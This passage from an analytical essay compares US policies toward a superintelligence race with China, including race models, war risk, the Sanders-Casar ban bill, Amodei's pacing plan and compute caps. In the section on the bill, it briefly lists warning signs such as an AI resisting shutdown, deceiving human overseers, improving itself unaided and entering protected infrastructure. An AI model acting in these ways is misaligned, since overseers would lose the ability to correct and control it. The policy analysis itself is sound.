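or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. More rivals and more enmity therefore make teams less careful, while a larger *μ* makes them more careful because ability then counts for more than cutting corners.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the chances of disaster are:

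| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Halving enmity would cut the 60% in the top row to 20%. Knowledge can add to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Teams are therefore safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

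This model offers the best reason to think that an American ban might make the world safer even if China carried on, because a developer with no rivals can take the time to be careful. But China has several ambitious developers, and they would still compete with one another. The model also assumes that a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Miotti believes, even a developer with no competitors could cause a disaster.

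### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, *m*. If one country's score is ahead of another's by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*md*</sup>),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, the country in front has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. Highly decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners pays only when a small gain in speed greatly improves the odds.

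The effect of knowing a rival's capabilities also depends on how decisive the race is. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both countries' capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in very decisive races. This partly reverses the earlier result and makes inspections look safer, since they would inevitably give each government some information about the other's progress.

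The race for the atomic bomb illustrates the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller was still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had a similar effect on the American satellite programme, which President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and South Africa's neighbours could hardly have competed.

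A lead in AI may be increasingly decisive as developers learn which methods reliably work, and recursive self-improvement would make even small leads matter more. If so, news that China has almost caught up could make both countries less careful, even if the news is wrong.

A bigger American lead may not reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technology. In the model, a state that is behind holds back unless it catches up, provided it is weak or only moderately hostile. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work of this kind found that a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. These results suggest that a desperate China might respond to the long lead Aschenbrenner wants by taking more risks, though neither country has yet been in the position the models describe.

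### A lead that provokes an attack

Falling far behind could also give a country a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs that many supporters of a race hold, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Such an advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to achieve it, they might prefer a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories to permanent subjection. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons.

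Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a significant risk that China would attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very hard because the data centres are so large. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The American lead will not last if Chinese spies can steal the work, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack. In one war game about such a race, the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

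Players in a war game do not have to live with the results. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why real governments might hold back from attacking a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

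Even so, Rendall and colleagues think governments might run the risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. Taiwan adds to the danger because it was already a likely cause of war and makes so many of the world's advanced chips. A weaker nuclear power might also hand launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

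A lead of several months in chatbots and hacking tools seems very unlikely to start a war. The danger would grow with the long, visible and decisive lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for. Mutual assured AI malfunction would make the threat of attacking a rival's data centres into a policy, but countries have a reason to attack even without one. A unilateral American ban would remove China's reason to attack American data centres, though it might give the United States a reason to attack Chinese ones.

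### A worked example

The example below compares the two main dangers on one scale. All its numbers are illustrative. Loss of control costs 1, whoever causes it, and a Chinese lead with AI under control costs *h*. If the United States races, there is a 20% chance of losing control, and otherwise a 20% chance that China leads. If it adopts a unilateral ban, the chance of losing control falls to 10%, because fewer developers are racing, but otherwise there is a 90% chance that China leads. The expected costs are:

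racing: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × *h*

unilateral ban: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *h*

| | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 0.28 | 0.216 |
| **Unilateral ban** | 0.505 | 0.181 |

Racing is clearly better if a Chinese lead is half as bad as loss of control, while the ban is slightly better if a Chinese lead is only a tenth as bad. The two options are equal when it is about 15% as bad. Someone can therefore believe there is a 20% chance of losing control, which is alarmingly high, and still reasonably oppose a unilateral ban.

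A joint halt is easier to defend. Suppose it causes no loss if it works and as much loss as a unilateral ban if it fails, which happens with probability *c*. At *h* = 0.5 its expected loss is 0.505*c*, which is less than the loss from racing as long as *c* is below about 0.55. The halt could therefore be slightly more likely to fail than to succeed and still be the better choice. At *h* = 0.1 it is better than racing however likely it is to fail. The assumption about failure is pessimistic, because it has the United States remain stopped while China cheats. If American developers noticed in time and resumed, failure might be no worse than racing.

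The example leaves out the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, that a halt would delay or prevent. If forgoing them added a loss of 0.1 to a successful joint halt, the halt would beat racing at *h* = 0.5 only if *c* were below about 0.44. The example also leaves out war. A 5% chance of a war half as bad as loss of control would add 0.025 to the expected loss from racing. That would strengthen the case for a joint halt but leave the unilateral ban far from competitive at *h* = 0.5.

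It also treats the decision as final, but the United States could race for a year and then stop, or repeal a ban when it learned more. Nobody could undo a loss of control over AI, which is a reason to wait, but a lead that China built during a long ban might be nearly as hard to reverse.

Finally, the inputs depend on one another. Chinese developers have published less about safety and done worse in many tests, so the danger under a ban might not fall to 10%. If it stayed at 20%, the ban would be worse than racing at any positive value of *h*. *h* also depends on the policy. A close race might put China ahead by a few months, while a permanent American ban could put it ahead by many years, so using a single value of *h* probably makes the ban look better than it is.

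### The numbers people dispute

The most obvious disagreement is about how likely loss of control is. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. OpenAI's Sam Altman says only that it is "not zero", according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. These figures are opinions, and researchers who build AI have no proven skill at forecasting what it will do to civilisation.

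People also disagree about *h*, even when they agree about the technology. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may think extinction incomparably worse than Chinese domination, because people might one day recover from domination. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, which would put *h* much closer to 1. Katzke and Futerman show that a government that counts the two outcomes as equally bad will build superintelligence if it sees a 10% chance of losing control by doing so and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise.

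In the next table, *h* is still 0.5 and the chances of a Chinese lead are the same, but the danger of losing control varies. The first and last rows are invented to illustrate the two extremes.

| View of loss of control | Chance if racing | Chance under a ban | Cost of racing | Cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1% | 0.5% | 0.109 | 0.453 |
| In between | 20% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.505 |
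| Near certain | 95% | 90% | 0.955 | 0.945 |

People who think loss of control is unlikely can reject a unilateral ban because it would greatly increase the chance of a Chinese lead to reduce a danger that was already small. They can also reject a joint halt, since the benefits it gave up could easily be worth more than 0.109. But some of them, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect only slow change from AI. If they are right, a Chinese lead would matter less too, and there would be little reason to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to overwhelm China's military would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and that the rapid progress needed to create it would leave little time to learn how to control it. It is therefore hard to defend a high value of *h* together with a negligible chance of losing control.

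The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up the view at the other extreme. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turned it into a game in which both countries suffer the same enormous loss if either builds superintelligence. Neither can gain by building, even if the other does, so neither has reason to fear falling behind. But a ban in one country achieves nothing if the other builds anyway. In the table, even a ban that cuts the danger from 95% to 90% barely improves on racing. A joint halt would be far better at almost any chance of success, since even one that was 70% likely to fail would have an expected loss of about 0.66. On this view, a unilateral ban is worth having mainly if it buys time or makes China more likely to stop.

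## Policies between a unilateral ban and an unrestrained race

By early December 2026, the main American proposals ranged from permanently banning superintelligence to refusing to slow down at all. The most useful way to compare them is by what each would do about China.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

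The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed before it reached Congress. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A model that merely equals people at many tasks no longer qualifies.

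However, the ban also covers models that show certain warning signs. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026) lists these as substantially speeding up AI research, improving themselves without human help, resisting shutdown, deceiving human overseers, getting into protected infrastructure without permission, and helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, some existing models may already show the first of these signs.

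The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). That is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so American companies could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. They could not train or fine-tune a model above the threshold, or deploy one they had not already released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The Department of Homeland Security began work about three months after Congress created it, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A department that had to hire scarce AI experts would probably take longer, and the pause could easily outlast a seven-month American lead.

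Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people working outside authorised companies. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and the assets involved, but none of these penalties would apply to a laboratory in Beijing.

The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) ("US Democrats plan bill to ban super AI permanently"), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, suggests this could mean restrictions on countries that keep building outside an agreement. But the sponsors' summaries do not make the ban or the pause conditional on China agreeing to the same. The bill is therefore a unilateral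 ban with a plan to make it international later, and the objection that a ban would leave the field to China applies almost in full.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, asked her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. The bill expires with the current Congress in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

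### A ban that waits for China

Congress could pass the same ban but have it take effect only when China adopted an equivalent one. This would remove the worst outcome in the earlier game, where the United States stops and China builds. With a 20% chance of losing control, the United States loses 2.60 in that outcome. Washington would not have to trust Beijing before passing the law, because American companies would continue until China stopped. If China refused, the United States would lose 1.80, the same as in a race.

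If the chance of losing control were 5%, however, each country would gain by cheating, so a conditional ban depends almost entirely on verification. The president would presumably have to certify that China had stopped. A president who opposed the ban could refuse to certify anything, and one who distrusted China could end the ban on weak evidence. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the tests into the law, for example by requiring inspectors in every large declared data centre.

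A conditional ban would also do nothing until China acts, so it would be little use to someone who expects a dangerous system within a year or two. And because it would freeze the American lead, Beijing might want better access to chips in return for accepting it. Still, passing such a law would show how China responds to an offer of equal limits, which Washington has not yet made.

### Pausing first, then negotiating

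The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, wants the United States to pause before China has agreed to anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes the sequence:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
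2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI's draft treaty is one of the deals Lifland has in mind.
3. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the government tries to slow China down.

Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, this plan includes a response if China refuses, but it would still shrink the American lead. If American developers pause for three months of talks and China keeps up its present speed, a seven-month lead falls to four. They could then stay just ahead for another two years by averaging 83% of their former speed. Without the pause, they could average 74% over the whole 27 months and end in the same place. The early pause therefore does not increase the total slowing that the lead allows, unless it helps bring about a deal or slows China.

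Someone who thinks the most useful safety research will come later, on more capable models, would rather save the time that the American lead provides. Lifland argues for using it now to negotiate, because a deal could provide far more time than the lead could. But China could drag out the talks while its companies caught up, so an American president would need to set a deadline and be willing to keep to it.

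### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as those governments would accept it and others could verify it.

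In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlines American legislation. He calls for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. The pacing rules would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, including one that a company uses only internally.

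Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei does not ask China to do anything before American companies slow down, so under his plan they can slow down only as much as the US lead over China allows.

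He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It is hard to know how much weight to give this promise. The sponsors of the proposed ban say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar pledges in earlier years and that none of them has done anything meaningful to honour them (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the November essay but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams (2026), that bill was an industry draft from October that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says that laws based on his five principles will now be one of his top priorities.

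### How much time each measure buys

The most specific part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period. A company that develops a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The company could test the model in the meantime. Because each generation of models helps to build the next, the delays would add up as AI took over more of the research.

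Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay later milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
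| 60–90 day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the long wait come from the middle of very wide ranges. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force while AI is taking over its own development. A wait that only Anthropic observed would do little to slow OpenAI.

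The training delay gains so little time because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments with existing models, and they may start the postponed run with a better method. Lifland suspects that the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, but people who judge the delay by its length will still greatly overestimate its effect on capabilities. Six weeks of security work may be worthwhile in itself, though.

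A delay of five months or less fits within most measurements of the American lead, which range from about four to nine months. The United States could therefore probably adopt the waiting period without China's help, but this would leave only a few months of the lead for other precautions.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objected that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland likes the waiting period but wants it longer. He also favours caps on research compute, which would limit how much computing power a company could use to develop AI but let it use the rest to serve customers.

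Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises with about the square root of compute. On that rough basis, a company capped at half its research compute would work at about 70% of its former speed, one capped at a quarter at about half, and one capped at a tenth at about 30%. A cap might slow research more once AI systems do most of it, since they also run on compute.

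Another advantage of a cap over Amodei's safety thresholds is that inspectors can measure compute without judging how dangerous a model is. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to make that judgement reliably. They worry that dangerous projects would continue with official approval. Lifland nonetheless thinks the government should have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

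But a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. It could hold back safety research unless the law exempted that work, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label other work as safety. The cap would also have to tighten over time. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a company whose research compute was cut to a third could still reach that capability a year later. A severe cap would provide more time than the waiting period, but the US could quickly lose its lead if China did not slow down too.

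### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, and that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small". Lifland infers that Amodei thinks slowing down at home would be enough, because the November essay seldom mentions international coordination, but Amodei does not say so outright.

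Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. They do not believe that one or two more years of research, even with help from AI systems, would give researchers high confidence that they know how to align a superintelligence. The American lead is much shorter than the slowdown they think is needed, so they conclude that safety probably requires an agreement with China.

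Some arithmetic helps to show how much slowing each view requires. Suppose American developers working at full speed are *T* months from a dangerous capability, China is *L* months behind, and China works at a fraction *r* of its present speed. The United States can delay by

(*T* + *L*)/*r* − *T* months

before China gets there first. With *T* at 24 and *L* at seven, the longest delay is only seven months if China keeps its present speed, so even one extra year is too long. If China slowed to three-quarters of its speed, the limit would be about 17 months. A five-year delay would be possible only if China fell to about 37% of its present speed and stayed there for seven years.

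Amodei's plan therefore also depends on what happens in China, although it requires much less of China than Lifland's does. If losing access to new American models set Chinese companies back by about six months, as earlier estimates suggest, he might get his year. A second year would be unlikely without tighter chip controls, a larger lead or Chinese cooperation.

Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz can show how long alignment will take, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Amodei points out that current models provide much evidence about what goes wrong. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that the same approach will keep working. The objection is fair, because safeguards that work on a system people can correct may not work on one that can outwit them.

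The consequences of being wrong also differ. If Lifland is too pessimistic, a long halt would delay new medicines and other benefits for years, and a badly handled pause might give China the lead. If Amodei is too optimistic, companies may find they need more time only after they have used up the US lead. The United States would then need an agreement with China quickly and would have less to offer. Serious talks about a halt would therefore be a useful precaution even for someone who thinks Amodei is probably right.

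### The administration's refusal to slow down

The Trump administration's policy is to stay ahead of China. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have meant AI in general, but he also said he would not rein it in. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. Amodei's proposal to let the government block models would be hard to reconcile with that order.

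The administration accepts some oversight. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and the White House later backed an accord that Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast companies can improve their models.

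Refusing to slow down is the best of these policies for keeping the lead, at least if American developers stay in control of what they build. But it gains no time for safety research and gives Beijing no reason to stop. The administration has been inconsistent even about keeping the lead. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January and then restricted the rental of advanced chips in November.

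### Chip controls and an agreement with China

Anyone who wants to both hold China back and reach an agreement with it has to explain how the two aims are compatible. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He supports three bills to tighten those controls. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The AI OVERWATCH Act (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*, 2026) covers exports to high-risk buyers.

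Beijing sees such controls as proof that Americans want to hold China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Amodei would reply that the controls protect the lead, and that American companies need that lead to be able to slow down at all. Anthropic also argues that a larger lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety. That may be true if China concludes that it cannot catch up, but it might instead decide it has to build its own chips faster.

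Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would first pause and offer China a deal, and would pursue further ways to slow China only if the talks failed. This order would give China less reason to treat the offer as a trick, but the United States would give up part of its lead before taking new measures to protect it. The Sanders-Casar bill calls for both agreements and export controls without saying which should come first.

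There is a good argument for keeping the existing controls until inspections begin, because Washington can lift a restriction at any time, but chips sold to China will keep working for years. That argument doesn't extend to new controls, which would add to Chinese suspicion just as talks were starting. As a compromise, the United States could tell Beijing now which controls it would lift and what China would have to do in return. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach by letting members buy chips under supervision. It is unclear whether Beijing would value the offer, since it told Chinese companies to hold off on buying the H200 when the United States approved sales of the chip.
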